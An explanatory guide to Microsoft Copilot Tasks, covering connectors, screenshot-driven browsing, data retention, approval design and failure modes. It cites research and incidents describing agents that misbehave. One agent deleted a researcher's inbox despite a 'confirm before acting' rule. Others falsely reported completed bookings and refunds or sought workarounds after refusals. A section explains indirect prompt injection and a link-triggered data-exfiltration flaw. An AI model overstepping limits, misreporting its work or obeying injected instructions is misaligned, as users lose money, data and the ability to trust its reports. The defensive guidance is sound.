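Microsoft doesn't explain how Copilot chooses when it could use either a connector or the browser. A connector should usually be faster and less error-prone, since the service returns the data directly and Copilot has no page layout to misread. In ordinary chats, a prompt such as "What's on my Outlook calendar tomorrow?" makes Copilot ask for permission to connect to Outlook, so naming the service in a task is a sensible way to steer it toward the connector.

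A single task can use more than one route. To plan a birthday party, the agent might read the guest list from OneDrive, look for venues in the browser and draft the invitations through Gmail. It has to check the result of each step before taking the next, because the plan may no longer work. If the first venue is full that day, the agent should try another instead of filling in the booking form.

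Copilot produces an activity summary after each completed job, according to Barry's *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Stops Talking and Starts Doing*. Microsoft hasn't published a sample, so it is hard to know how detailed these summaries are.

### Screenshots, clicks and typing

Tasks almost certainly operates the browser in the same cycle that Microsoft documented for Copilot Actions, taking a screenshot, then clicking, scrolling or pressing a key, then taking another screenshot. Microsoft confirms on the Tasks support page that Copilot may take screenshots to understand and complete the task.

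Microsoft doesn't describe what happens between the screenshot and the click. In computer-using agents generally, the software sends an AI model the user's goal, the latest screenshot and some record of the steps so far. The model identifies what is on the page, such as a search box at the top or a greyed-out button. It then returns one action in a form that software can execute, such as a click 640 pixels across and 410 pixels down. A separate program performs the click and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the click succeeded.

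Some agents also read the page's code, which gives them a button's exact label even if the button is tiny on the screen. Copilot Tasks may or may not do this.

The cycle makes browser work slow because every click needs another round of image processing. If each round took five seconds, an order needing 40 rounds would take over three minutes, about as long as a person might take.

Another weakness is that a screenshot is a still image. If a pop-up appears just after the screenshot and pushes the "Add to basket" button down the page, the click may land on something else. The next screenshot should show the mistake, but the click will already have taken effect.

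### Ordering a pizza

One of Microsoft's sample requests is "Order pizza for my family tonight." No connector on Microsoft's list covers restaurants, so the agent needs the browser. Microsoft hasn't published a real run, but one might go like this:

1. The agent searches for a pizzeria that delivers nearby and opens its website.
2. A screenshot shows a box for the delivery address. The agent gets the user's approval and types the address.
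3. It adds the pizzas, then checks a new screenshot of the basket to see whether the sizes and quantities are right.
4. At the checkout, it asks for approval or hands the browser to the user.
5. It reads the confirmation page and reports the price and delivery time.

The user may have to take over earlier if the site requires a login or restricts automated visitors. Copilot may need the user's approval before using some categories of site, and Microsoft blocks others entirely.

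Copilot takes no screenshots during a takeover. But Microsoft acknowledges that once the user returns control, the next screenshot may show anything they typed that is still on the screen. Most websites replace a password with dots, but a card number or home address often stays readable. It is therefore safer to finish paying and wait until the payment form has gone before returning control.

In 2025, Microsoft stated that Copilot had no access to anything the user entered in the Actions browser. The newer wording is less reassuring but probably more accurate. Microsoft also states that Copilot doesn't store passwords, credit card numbers, bank details or government ID numbers, but it doesn't explain how this works if one of them appears in a screenshot. Copilot might blur the number or discard the image, but users can't rely on either.

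### Making a slide deck from a mailbox

If the mailbox is on Outlook.com or Gmail, Copilot can produce Microsoft's launch example, a slide deck made from emails, attachments and images, without opening any web pages. According to Microsoft, Copilot sends its request to the mail service, which processes it using its normal functions and the account's existing permissions. The service returns the matching emails. Copilot can then pick out the useful material, turn any figures into charts and write the file.

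Copilot takes no page screenshots in this version of the task because it doesn't use the browser. That changes if the user also asks for competitors' prices from the web, or if the mailbox provider has no connector. Without a connector, the agent would probably have to open the inbox in the cloud browser, and its screenshots could include emails unrelated to the presentation.

Making the deck could expose more private information than ordering the pizza, even though it involves no screenshots. The pizza order requires an address, a payment and a few public web pages, while the deck might mean searching years of correspondence. Microsoft says Copilot keeps no separate copy of data from connected services, but its replies stay in the conversation history, including any personal data they contain. If Copilot quotes a salary from an email, the salary is then in both the history and the mailbox.

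### Models and isolation

Microsoft hasn't named the AI model or models behind Tasks. It says people can choose "between leading AI models for different kinds of work" in the updated Copilot app, but this describes the app as a whole and doesn't identify which models ran in the preview. Tasks might also use one model to plan and another to read screenshots. Without this information, people can't infer much about how well Tasks works from a model's published test scores.

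Microsoft has also disclosed little about how it isolates each session. Actions used a virtual machine, and Microsoft said in its launch post that Tasks has "its own computer and browser". Barry describes the setup as a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Milan Parikh, a data architect at Cytel, told Barry that autonomous work at this level would be impractical without the separation, which allows Microsoft to log every action and add layers of security.

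Parikh doesn't work for Microsoft and seems to be describing what such a design makes possible. The comment about impracticality is a bit strong, since Browse with Copilot already carries out multi-step jobs in the user's own browser. The comment is more convincing for jobs that have to run while the user is away.

Microsoft doesn't say whether it creates a new virtual machine for each task, whether it wipes the machine afterwards, or how it separates one customer's session from another's.

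Saved cookies help the user stay signed in "across browser-based tasks", so sign-ins can apparently carry over from one task to another. If someone signs in to a shop on Monday and saves the cookies, a rental search on Wednesday may run in a browser that is still signed in to the shop. A prompt injection on a rental site could then put the shop account at risk. If sign-ins do carry over, it would be sensible to delete the cookies after any task that needed a sensitive login.

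### What running off the user's device changes

Barry reported that Tasks can keep working even when the user's device is inactive. Its design suggests the same, though Microsoft doesn't state this outright.

Running the browser in the cloud also protects some things on the user's computer. The agent presumably can't access passwords saved in the user's own browser, as Microsoft stated for Actions. A harmful file that the agent downloads would probably be saved to Microsoft's machine first, although the user could still open it if the agent included it in the results.

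Microsoft says Cowork can't access files on the user's device, but works with OneDrive and other connected cloud services. Tasks probably has a similar restriction, so the user would have to upload a local file or keep it in connected storage.

Running a task on a separate cloud computer does not protect the user's accounts. If the agent deletes a dentist appointment from Outlook.com, the appointment disappears from the user's phone too. An order placed in the cloud browser charges a real card.

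Kseniya Kobryn, the chief executive of Symphony Solutions, warned in Barry's article that giving an agent permanent access to email, documents and accounts is like hiring someone "with keys to everything". That is the worst case, because users choose which services to connect. When they authorise a connector, they select an account and what data Copilot can access. Someone who wants a weekly calendar summary doesn't need to connect their file storage.

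### What Microsoft keeps

Microsoft's rules differ by type of data. The table combines its rules for Tasks with its general rules for Copilot. The 18-month figure comes from the general rules.

| Data | What Microsoft keeps | For how long | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task history | Prompts and replies | 18 months by default | Delete some or all of it |
| Screenshots | Pages the agent works on, except during a takeover | "A limited time" | Take over before typing private details |
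| Cookies | Encrypted sign-in cookies, if the user allows it | Up to 30 days | Delete them or turn storage off |
| Task memory | Details such as preferences and important dates | No period given | Delete it or turn memory off |
| Connector data | No separate copy, but replies may contain it | As long as the reply | Unlink the service, delete the conversation |
| Logs and outputs | Records and results of tasks | "Limited periods" | No separate setting described |

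Microsoft said it kept screenshots from Actions for up to 30 days and deleted them sooner if the user deleted the conversation. It hasn't made either promise for Tasks.

The 18-month period comes from Microsoft's privacy FAQ for the older Copilot app, where the preview appeared. The version released on 18 August 2026 has separate privacy articles. According to Microsoft, updating to it also moves files shared or generated in the older app to OneDrive. Deleting a conversation may not delete a slide deck created in it, so someone who wants to remove the deck may also need to check OneDrive.

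According to Microsoft, turning off personalisation erases Copilot's memory but not past conversations. The "Delete all Memory" button also leaves past conversations in place.

Microsoft also puts some Tasks interactions through automated and human review, for safety and to improve its products. According to its general FAQ, users can't opt out of human review, and outside research organisations may help review Copilot conversations. Microsoft doesn't specify whether reviewers of Tasks see the screenshots, but they might, because it keeps screenshots partly for safety and troubleshooting.

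Signed-in users can use the "Training on conversation activity" setting under Privacy to stop Microsoft from training its AI models on their activity. Opting out applies only to future conversations, and Microsoft can still use the data for general product improvements, advertising and security. Under the older app's rules, Microsoft also excludes users under 18 and everyone in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea, from training.

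Microsoft doesn't train on screenshots from Tasks or on data from connected services, whatever the user's training setting. It's less clear whether it trains on a reply that summarises an email, because the reply is both conversation activity and data from a connected service. Microsoft states that it doesn't train on email contents and that it removes identifying details from training data. Anyone who doesn't want to depend on how Microsoft classifies the summary can turn off training before connecting a mailbox.

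### Cookies and a monthly task

The 30-day limit on cookies could interrupt a monthly task. Microsoft doesn't discuss this case, so it is an inference from the calendar.

If a task downloads an electricity bill on the first of every month and the user signs in to the supplier's website during the 1 January run, the saved cookie would expire by 31 January. On 1 February, the agent would probably have to wait for the user to sign in again. Seven months have 31 days, so this could happen at least seven times a year. After a 30-day month, whether the user has to sign in again might depend on the time of day.

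With a weekly task, the user could stay signed in indefinitely if each visit renews the cookie and restarts the 30 days. If the 30 days run from the first sign-in, the task would work on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 and stop working on day 35. The website can also end the session earlier, and many banks do so within minutes.

Using a connector, if one exists, avoids the problem because connectors don't depend on a browser cookie. Otherwise, it helps to schedule the monthly run for a time when the user can sign in.

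### The Tasks view

While a task runs, the Tasks view shows the steps the agent is taking and the websites or actions involved. The user can stop the task with an interrupt button or take control of the browser. The user can also pause, reschedule, turn off or delete a scheduled task. Stopping a task presumably doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, so the user should check what has changed.

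Cowork's equivalent, My tasks, has filters for tasks that are in progress, complete, scheduled or waiting for the user's input. The last filter is particularly useful for background work, because a task that needs an answer can otherwise go unnoticed. Cowork users can also choose whether a pause takes effect immediately or after the current step. Waiting seems safer if the agent is halfway through editing a file.

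Deleting Copilot history can leave web apps that Tasks built still running. *What Actually Happens When You Delete Your Copilot History via Privacy Settings* (Petr_Calgary, 2026) described an experiment on 2 May with an account that had several scheduled tasks, as well as web apps that Tasks had built and put online. Microsoft's launch examples hadn't included building web apps. After the user deleted all Copilot history, the conversations and scheduled tasks were gone, but every app still worked at its saved address.

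This was one user's test, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. But anyone planning to clear their history should first copy the wording and timing of any scheduled task they want to keep. They should also save the address of every app, including those they no longer want, because an app that displays personal information could stay online after Copilot's only link to it is gone.

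## When Copilot asks for approval

When Microsoft announced Copilot Tasks, it promised that the agent would ask for consent before "meaningful actions" such as spending money or sending a message. Microsoft's support page lists five kinds of action for which Copilot asks for approval or hands control to the user. The cases in the last column are illustrative.

| Kind of action | Microsoft's examples | Where it might come up |
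|---|---|---|
| Payments | Completing a purchase, submitting payment | Ordering a pizza |
| Personal information sent to websites | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Filling in a plumber's contact form |
| Actions involving other people | Emails, messages | Sending party invitations |
| Account changes | Deleting files, modifying cloud storage, cancelling subscriptions, changing settings | Cancelling an unused streaming service |
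| Sensitive submissions | Health-related submissions, government documents, security-related changes | Sending a form to a clinic |

A step can belong to more than one row. Reserving a restaurant table usually costs nothing, but the form asks for a name and phone number, so Copilot should stop before submitting it. Microsoft presents the five kinds as examples, so Copilot may also ask for approval in other cases.

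The list covers what Copilot sends or changes but not what it reads, so once someone has connected a mailbox, Copilot apparently needs no further approval to open a particular email. The list also doesn't mention calendars, although Microsoft includes deleting a calendar event among the actions that call for supervision in Browse with Copilot, the feature that runs in the user's own Edge browser. Anyone worried about losing an appointment could add "ask me before you move or delete anything" to the request.

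Microsoft doesn't show what an approval request in Tasks looks like. For Cowork, it describes a dialog that previews the planned action, with a button named after the action, such as "Send" or "Create", and a "Cancel" button. Cowork also asks before writing files, which isn't on the list of five.

### Approvals, takeovers and questions

Copilot may also pause because the user has to do something or provide missing information. A task such as hiring a plumber could involve every kind of pause.

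Suppose Copilot has drafted a message accepting a $180 quote and asks for approval to send it. If the user agrees, Copilot sends the message, and the user has probably committed to the job.

If the plumber's website then requires a card deposit, Copilot may ask the user to take over the cloud browser, enter the card details and press the payment button. A takeover is a stronger safeguard than an approval because the user sees the plumber's own page instead of Copilot's description of it. But the user has to be there, so it doesn't suit a job that runs overnight.

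Copilot might also ask whether Tuesday or Thursday is better. Answering "Thursday" shouldn't count as permission to book. Cowork offers answers to choose from and a "Skip" button, which lets it continue without an answer. Skipping is fairly safe if Cowork will still ask before it books, but riskier if the user has already approved the booking.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well personal agents remember when their users want to be interrupted, makes the same distinction. It doesn't count a request for a time, recipient or budget as asking for permission. It also doesn't count "shall I continue?" when it's unclear which action the question refers to. Users could apply this standard to Copilot and ask what "continue" means before agreeing.

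A good request can combine a warning with a choice. *SEAM* (2026) tests whether computer-using agents act on warnings they have come across. In one test, an agent running on a DeepSeek model had to book a hot tub for a pregnant woman. It stopped before booking and offered to book for someone else, find a safer treatment or go ahead anyway. Agents don't do this reliably. In another run, the agent began its final message by saying it had "stopped short" of confirming, but it had already placed the order.

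### Approval in advance

A scheduled task may need approval when nobody is around to give it. To avoid this, Microsoft says Copilot "may ask for required approvals during setup" so that later runs can go ahead unattended. The same page also says that users must explicitly approve sensitive actions or complete them personally. These statements are compatible only if approval given during setup can cover sensitive actions in later runs, such as purchases.

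Microsoft does not say how specific these advance approvals are. An approval might cover one payment to one hotel up to a fixed amount, or any payment the task seems to need. Microsoft also does not say whether an approval expires, or what happens when a run reaches an action that nobody approved during setup. Presumably the task waits for the user, but it might skip the step or fail.

It is equally unclear whether approving a schedule in Cowork, such as "every evening at 8", also approves the emails Cowork would send at 8.

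### The hotel example

One of Microsoft's launch examples was to monitor hotel rates and "auto-rebook when the price drops". In a hypothetical case, a user has booked a room for $600, the price of the same room drops to $540, and cancelling the original booking costs $75. Switching would cost $615 in total, so an agent with approval to rebook when the price drops would follow its instructions and lose the user $15.

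A maximum price doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the user had approved any rate up to $550, the $540 room would qualify. The limit has to apply to the total, including the cancellation fee. With a $75 fee, the new rate must be below $525 for the user to save anything. Someone who wants to save at least $30 could set a maximum total of $570, which allows rates up to $495.

Room type and refund terms matter too. The table compares four offers under the loose approval and under an approval that sets a $570 total and requires the same room type and refund terms.

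| New offer | Total with $75 fee | Compared with $600 | Loose approval | Precise approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $540, same room and terms | $615 | $15 loss | Rebook | Keep |
| $480, smaller room | $555 | $45 saving | Rebook | Keep |
| $500, same room, non-refundable | $575 | $25 saving | Rebook | Keep |
| $490, same room and terms | $565 | $35 saving | Rebook | Rebook |

Switching to the non-refundable offer costs $575 whether or not the trip happens. Keeping the original booking costs $600 if the trip happens and $75 if it doesn't, or $600 − $525*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of cancelling the trip. Switching is cheaper on average only if *p* is below 25/525, or about 5%.

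The cancellation fee can also change after the user approves. Many hotels allow free cancellation until a few days before arrival. Switching to the $540 rate saves $60 before that deadline but loses $15 once the fee applies. Someone who sets up the task while cancellation is free might not think to mention a fee.

A safer approval would read something like this:

> Rebook only once, and only if the new rate plus the current cost of cancelling my old booking is $570 or less, including taxes. Keep the same hotel, dates and room type, with refund terms at least as good. Confirm the new room before you cancel the old one. If you can't check all of this, ask me.

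Limiting the task to one rebooking stops it from paying a fee every time the price falls. Confirming the new room before canceling the old one keeps the user from ending up without a room, though both bookings may be on the card for a while.

Even this wording may not set a hard limit. Copilot's software might store the $570 and block any booking above it, or the figure might only be part of the text that the AI model reads, which the model could misread or ignore. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

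Until Microsoft explains how it enforces advance approvals, it seems wiser for users to have Tasks track the price and to approve each rebooking themselves. They might miss a brief sale, but they could also avoid paying for a room they don't want.

### Nightly unsubscribing

Microsoft also suggested having Tasks "automatically unsubscribe from promotional mail I never open" every evening. This doesn't obviously need approval under the five categories. Leaving a mailing list isn't quite the same as cancelling a subscription, though Copilot may have to submit the user's email address to a website.

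An advance approval would have to define "promotional" and "never", because an airline's newsletter might also include a warning that points are about to expire, and a mail service may not record emails read in a preview pane as opened. A more precise approval might cover senders whose last ten messages went unread over at least three months, exclude banks, schools and airlines, and allow no more than five removals a night.

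Mistaken unsubscribes are usually easy to undo, because people can rejoin most mailing lists. Unsubscribing is therefore better suited to advance approval than booking hotels, provided that Copilot lists the subscriptions it cancelled.

### Asking too often and too rarely

If Copilot found six unwanted newsletters every evening and asked about each one, the user would get 42 requests a week. Unsubscribing by hand might then be easier. The user might also start approving requests without reading them, which is worse than having no requests if it creates a false sense of control. But a single broad approval during setup removes the chance to catch a mistake later. Grouping each evening's newsletters into one request would cut the number to seven a week and still let the user catch a mistake.

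Most of the evidence on careless approval comes from programmers' tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Consumers see fewer commands than programmers do, but a prompt like "Allow this action?" is no easier for them to judge when the agent is making a booking.

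Repeated approval also doesn't prove that someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A product that stops asking after ten quick approvals could therefore be relying on trust the user doesn't have. "Always allow" buttons carry a similar risk because they "silently widen" what the agent may do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

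*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents was often an automatic reviewer. This is an AI model that decides which actions may go ahead, and users may have little or no control over it.

Yan tested these approaches, along with rules set in advance, on 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,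 deleting things and accessing private information.

The advance rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The agent's automatic actions explain little of this gap, because participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

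The study has some weaknesses. No real money was at stake, and Yan added people to the advance-rules group after the random assignment had ended. Some of the "unrequested" actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight. Almost everyone allowed that call, and Yan counted this as a failure of protection. Still, a booking site might offer Copilot an extra like the lounge pass, and even among people who were asked to approve every action, about a third agreed to buy it.

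### Microsoft's research on when to stop

Researchers at Microsoft have built several agents that pause for user input. Microsoft hasn't said that Tasks uses any of this research, so it mainly helps in understanding the design problem.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that checks each action before carrying it out. Developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is "possibly" irreversible because it could open a menu or place an order. In such cases, a second AI model determines whether approval is needed.

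Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, running three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding items to a basket, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Four also asked for a third option besides yes and no. Cowork's dialog also lacks a third option, although users can send a correction while Cowork is working.

Several participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But another missed a notification and then found it hard to work out what the agent had done. An approval request that arrives six hours into a task should therefore include enough context for someone who has forgotten the details.

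Mozannar and colleagues also tested the value of asking for help, using an AI model in place of the user. On 162 test questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, though it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Real users may not help as much, because the simulated user had notes on how to solve each question and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The test also measured the benefit of supplying knowledge the agent lacked, and a user who can do that won't necessarily spot a bad payment.

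*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a later Microsoft paper, describes a small browser agent trained to stop at "critical points". These are binding steps that need the user's permission because they are hard to reverse, communicate on the user's behalf, or use personal information to complete a transaction. When booking a flight, for example, the agent should find the flight and stop before paying.

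In a test of 23 tasks on copies of popular websites, the agent stopped in time in 19. In two of the four failures, it marked an email as read, which is easy to undo. In another, it liked a social media post, as the user had asked. In the fourth, which was more serious, it published a post without confirmation. Twenty-three tasks are too few to show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

An agent that always stops before the final step leaves the user to finish every job. To avoid this, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains the successor to such an agent to ask for permission and then complete the step. The training distinguishes eight situations, based on whether the user has given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. "Book the Standard room" with dates doesn't count as permission to submit the booking, so the agent should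 fill in the form and ask. "You have my permission to submit the purchase" does count, so the agent should go ahead once it has the details.

This is a sensible rule for a one-off booking, but it wouldn't solve the hotel problem. The user can only grant or withhold permission, so a $570 limit would have to be in the task description, and the agent would have to apply it correctly without another check.

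Checks can also save time by catching mistakes early. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find and redo faulty work. In a study where 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. These people were already at their screens, though. If a user is at work or asleep, a pause could delay a background task by hours, so it makes more sense to reserve interruptions for steps that are expensive or hard to undo.

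### What to check before approving

For Cowork, Microsoft advises users to verify the recipients, content and other details in the approval dialog, and not to skip a request they are unsure about. The details that matter depend on the action:

- For any action, check that the task actually requires it. Someone who asked for a flight didn't necessarily ask for insurance.
- For a payment, look for the final total, including taxes, delivery and any fee for cancelling something else. Check the dates, quantity and refund terms as well.
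- Before sending a message, read the full text and the complete email address, since a mailbox may contain two people called Sam. Open any attachments.
- For a form, check which website will receive the information and whether it needs all of it. A plumber needs an address but not a date of birth.
- Before a cancellation or deletion, find out when it takes effect and whether it is possible to undo it.
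- For a recurring task, ask whether the approval covers one run or every future run, and set an end date.

If the request doesn't include these details, the user can ask for them or take over and read the page directly. An unfamiliar request is a reason to pause the task, because a malicious page may have prompted it.

Pressing "Cancel" may not end the requests either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way to reach the goal after a refusal. Someone who rejects a $25 lounge pass without explanation might next be asked to approve a $20 one from another seller. Replying "don't buy any extras" makes the reason clear.

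## How tasks go wrong and how to check the result

Approval requests give the user a chance to catch a mistake, but only when Copilot stops to ask. Between requests, it might search for the wrong week, stay stuck at a login page overnight, or report a restaurant booking that the restaurant never received. Some of these failures are easy to see in the Tasks view, but others show up only in the account that the task was supposed to change.

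### Misread requests

Suppose someone asks Copilot on a Monday to "move my dentist appointment to next Thursday". Copilot could reasonably choose a date three or ten days away. Either way, every step works and no error message appears.

The first sign of a mistake is usually a wrong date, search term or website in the steps Copilot shows. A user who spots a wrong date should stop the task immediately, check whether anything has already changed, and start again with the correct one.

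Errors are harder to notice in a result that is mostly right. A rental table with nine correct rows and one apartment in the wrong city would look fine at a glance. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary digital work, such as looking up travel insurance quotes. On 25 of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.4 while controlling a browser, but only eight results (32%) passed. A search-only version did about as well, so browser control didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

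### Blocked sites, expired sign-ins and stalled runs

If a website blocks automated visitors or a saved sign-in expires while nobody is around to take over, the task gets stuck waiting for input or produces a suspiciously short report. The user can sign in and return control to Copilot, then watch the next few steps to check that it has resumed in the right place. If the site still blocks Copilot, it is better to do that part by hand than to look for a way around the block.

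Tasks can also stall for no obvious reason. In *CoPilot Reset Request*, Cumbers (2026) described several failed or stalled attempts to produce a personal retirement plan, one of which lasted about 14 hours. The chat side of Copilot had started many tasks for pieces of the document, and the failed ones still counted toward a monthly quota. Despite an assurance in the chat, no warning appeared before the quota ran out. Cumbers had to wait until 1 July for more tasks. The people locked out in May had described a weekly limit, so Microsoft may have changed the period or applied different limits to different users.

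Cumbers got the explanation in the chat that the 14-hour task must have hung, which is plausible but could have been a guess. If a task has shown no new step for half an hour, stopping it seems more sensible than leaving it overnight. The user should check what the first attempt did before trying again, because a pizza order, for example, may have gone through just before the browser froze, and a second attempt would then order another pizza.

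### Failures reported as successes

The data architect Milan Parikh told Barry in March 2026 that detecting errors is a bigger problem for Copilot Tasks than carrying out the work. A checkout page might change, or the agent might skip a confirmation step, and the task would still appear to have succeeded. Dominik Tomicevic, the chief executive of Memgraph, added that when an agent keeps repeating a task while websites and inboxes change, small errors can grow unnoticed into large ones.

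Barry's article on the workplace technology site Reworked quotes two technology executives and a data architect, but doesn't say that any of them tested the preview. Their comments are thus informed expectations about agents in general. Memgraph works on graph technology, which the article suggests as part of the solution.

Still, tests of other agents support the concern. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls the problem "false success". In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either.

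Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The difference may be because the simulated customer in telecom tasks could check independently whether the fix had worked, though Advani cautions that one domain isn't enough to prove it. False successes made up about 6% of all conversations, which is still high for something like a refund.

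*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents that work in parallel and found that the system reported success in 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models on false completion claims, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the bad behaviours it found in coding work. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for Tasks.

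Asking an AI model whether the job is done is a poor check. Advani had five models try to pick out the false successes. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Asking Copilot "Did you definitely book it?" could easily produce another confident message.

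Often the user sees only a vague report. Parikh gave the example of "subscription managed", which leaves out what the agent did and how to reverse it. In the original request, users can ask for specific details, such as the order number, the final price and the date a cancellation takes effect. An agent could get these wrong too, but the user can look them up.

### Access wider than the job needs

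An agent can also have too much access even if it makes no mistakes. Someone might connect a mailbox to make one slide deck, then forget for six months that it is still connected. Parikh warned Barry of "scope creep", where an agent's access grows beyond what the user intended, and argued that users need finer controls than an on/off switch.

Microsoft states that Copilot accesses connected services only as needed for a task, whether the task runs once or repeatedly, so Barry's description of Tasks as having continuous visibility into a user's digital life seems too strong. But Microsoft's statement covers only how Copilot should use its access. A confused or manipulated agent could still use a connection that the task doesn't need.

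Copilot may have more access than it needs if a step opens emails or folders unrelated to the request, or if the Copilot settings list more connectors than the user's current tasks require. The remedy is to unlink the connectors that aren't in use. Deleting a recurring task probably doesn't unlink its mailbox, so it is worth unlinking the mailbox as well.

### Prompt injection

An AI model that reads a web page cannot reliably tell the page's ordinary content from instructions it should follow. Attackers can exploit this by putting instructions in a page, email or file that an agent is likely to read. Researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instructions come from outside content rather than from the person using the agent. For example, a rental listing might contain instructions, invisible to human visitors, to rank that apartment first or to enter the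 user's phone number on another site.

Such text already exists on real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of test pages for injection detectors, includes 32,187 examples with injections that appeared on live pages between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would come across an injection or how often an agent would obey it.

Microsoft warns Tasks users about "hidden or misleading instructions intended to manipulate automated systems", and gave a similar warning for Copilot Web Actions. It lists three signs to watch for:

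- Copilot goes to unexpected sites.
- It requests unfamiliar approvals.
- It attempts actions the user did not intend.

Microsoft advises pausing or cancelling the task and reviewing it before continuing. The user should also check sent messages, recent orders and account settings, in case something has already happened. Before running the task again, it would be sensible to delete the saved cookies, unlink connectors the task doesn't need, and exclude the suspicious site. If the agent was signed in to an important account, the user should change the password and sign out of all other sessions.

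These signs won't reveal every attack. A listing could cause Copilot to rank one apartment first without Copilot visiting a strange site or asking for anything. The user would notice only by comparing the report with the listings.

In 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis found a related flaw in Copilot itself that let a specially made link trigger a prompt automatically and send out the user's data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August, and the United Nations University reported that neither Microsoft nor Varonis had seen evidence of attackers using it before then. It was the third major Copilot flaw Varonis had found that year, and in all three a single harmless-looking link was enough to start the attack. Neither account mentions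 Tasks, but the flaw affected the personal version of Copilot, where Tasks was available. Even users who choose tasks carefully should therefore be wary of unfamiliar links that open Copilot.

Microsoft also tells users to "monitor the task closely", which is hard to reconcile with a product meant to work in the background. Watching the nightly email job from start to finish would save little time over sorting the email by hand, and users are unlikely to watch all 365 runs a year. Approval requests help, but approvals given during setup may remove some of those requests from runs that nobody is watching.

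A reasonable compromise is to watch the first two or three runs and then give unattended tasks very little power. A rental search that reads two named websites, has no connectors and can't book anything gives an attacker little to gain. Keeping private email and open-ended web browsing in separate tasks also helps, because an attacker who injects instructions into a task that does both could steal email and send it out over the web. Separating them doesn't make email tasks completely safe, since anyone who knows the user's address can send a message for the agent to read.

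### Why long and repeated tasks are fragile

A small error rate adds up over a long task. If each of *n* steps independently succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. The rates below are illustrative, since Microsoft hasn't published any for Tasks.

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 30-step task has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of finishing without an error. The risk of failure also grows when a task repeats. A weekly task that works 95% of the time has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of 12 clean runs in a row. Over a year of 52 runs, the chance of no failures falls to about 7%, and the user can expect two or three failures.

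The sum changes a lot if the agent notices its own mistakes and corrects them:

| Share of mistakes the agent corrects | Uncorrected errors per step | Chance that a 30-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% |
| Half | 1% | 74% |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 94% |

An agent that is fairly clumsy but checks each step can therefore beat a more precise one that never looks back.

Detecting an error is useful even when the agent can't fix it. Suppose the weekly task still fails 5% of the time, but the agent reports half of its failures. The chance of at least one unreported failure in 12 weeks falls from 46% to about 26%. The user can deal with the reported failures as they happen.

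Real errors aren't independent, though. If a listing site changes its layout in week five, the task may fail that week and every week after. For the same average success rate, this clustering makes 12 weeks without a failure more likely than the formula suggests, but it also makes a long run of failures more likely. An occasional check is good at catching a long run of failures but much worse at catching a single bad week.

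### What tests of similar agents show

Microsoft gave no success rate for Tasks when it announced the preview, and it doesn't seem to have published one since. The press doesn't seem to have published a hands-on review of the preview either. Corden wrote about what Tasks might do "if it worked as advertised", and TestingCatalog's favourable comments were about unreleased builds.

The ZDNet article *I paid Microsoft's premium Copilot agents to do my work* tested agents for research and analysis and found that they didn't produce useful results, according to the key points posted by the forum member Borg 386. The agents were apparently Researcher and Analyst, so the test isn't good evidence about Tasks.

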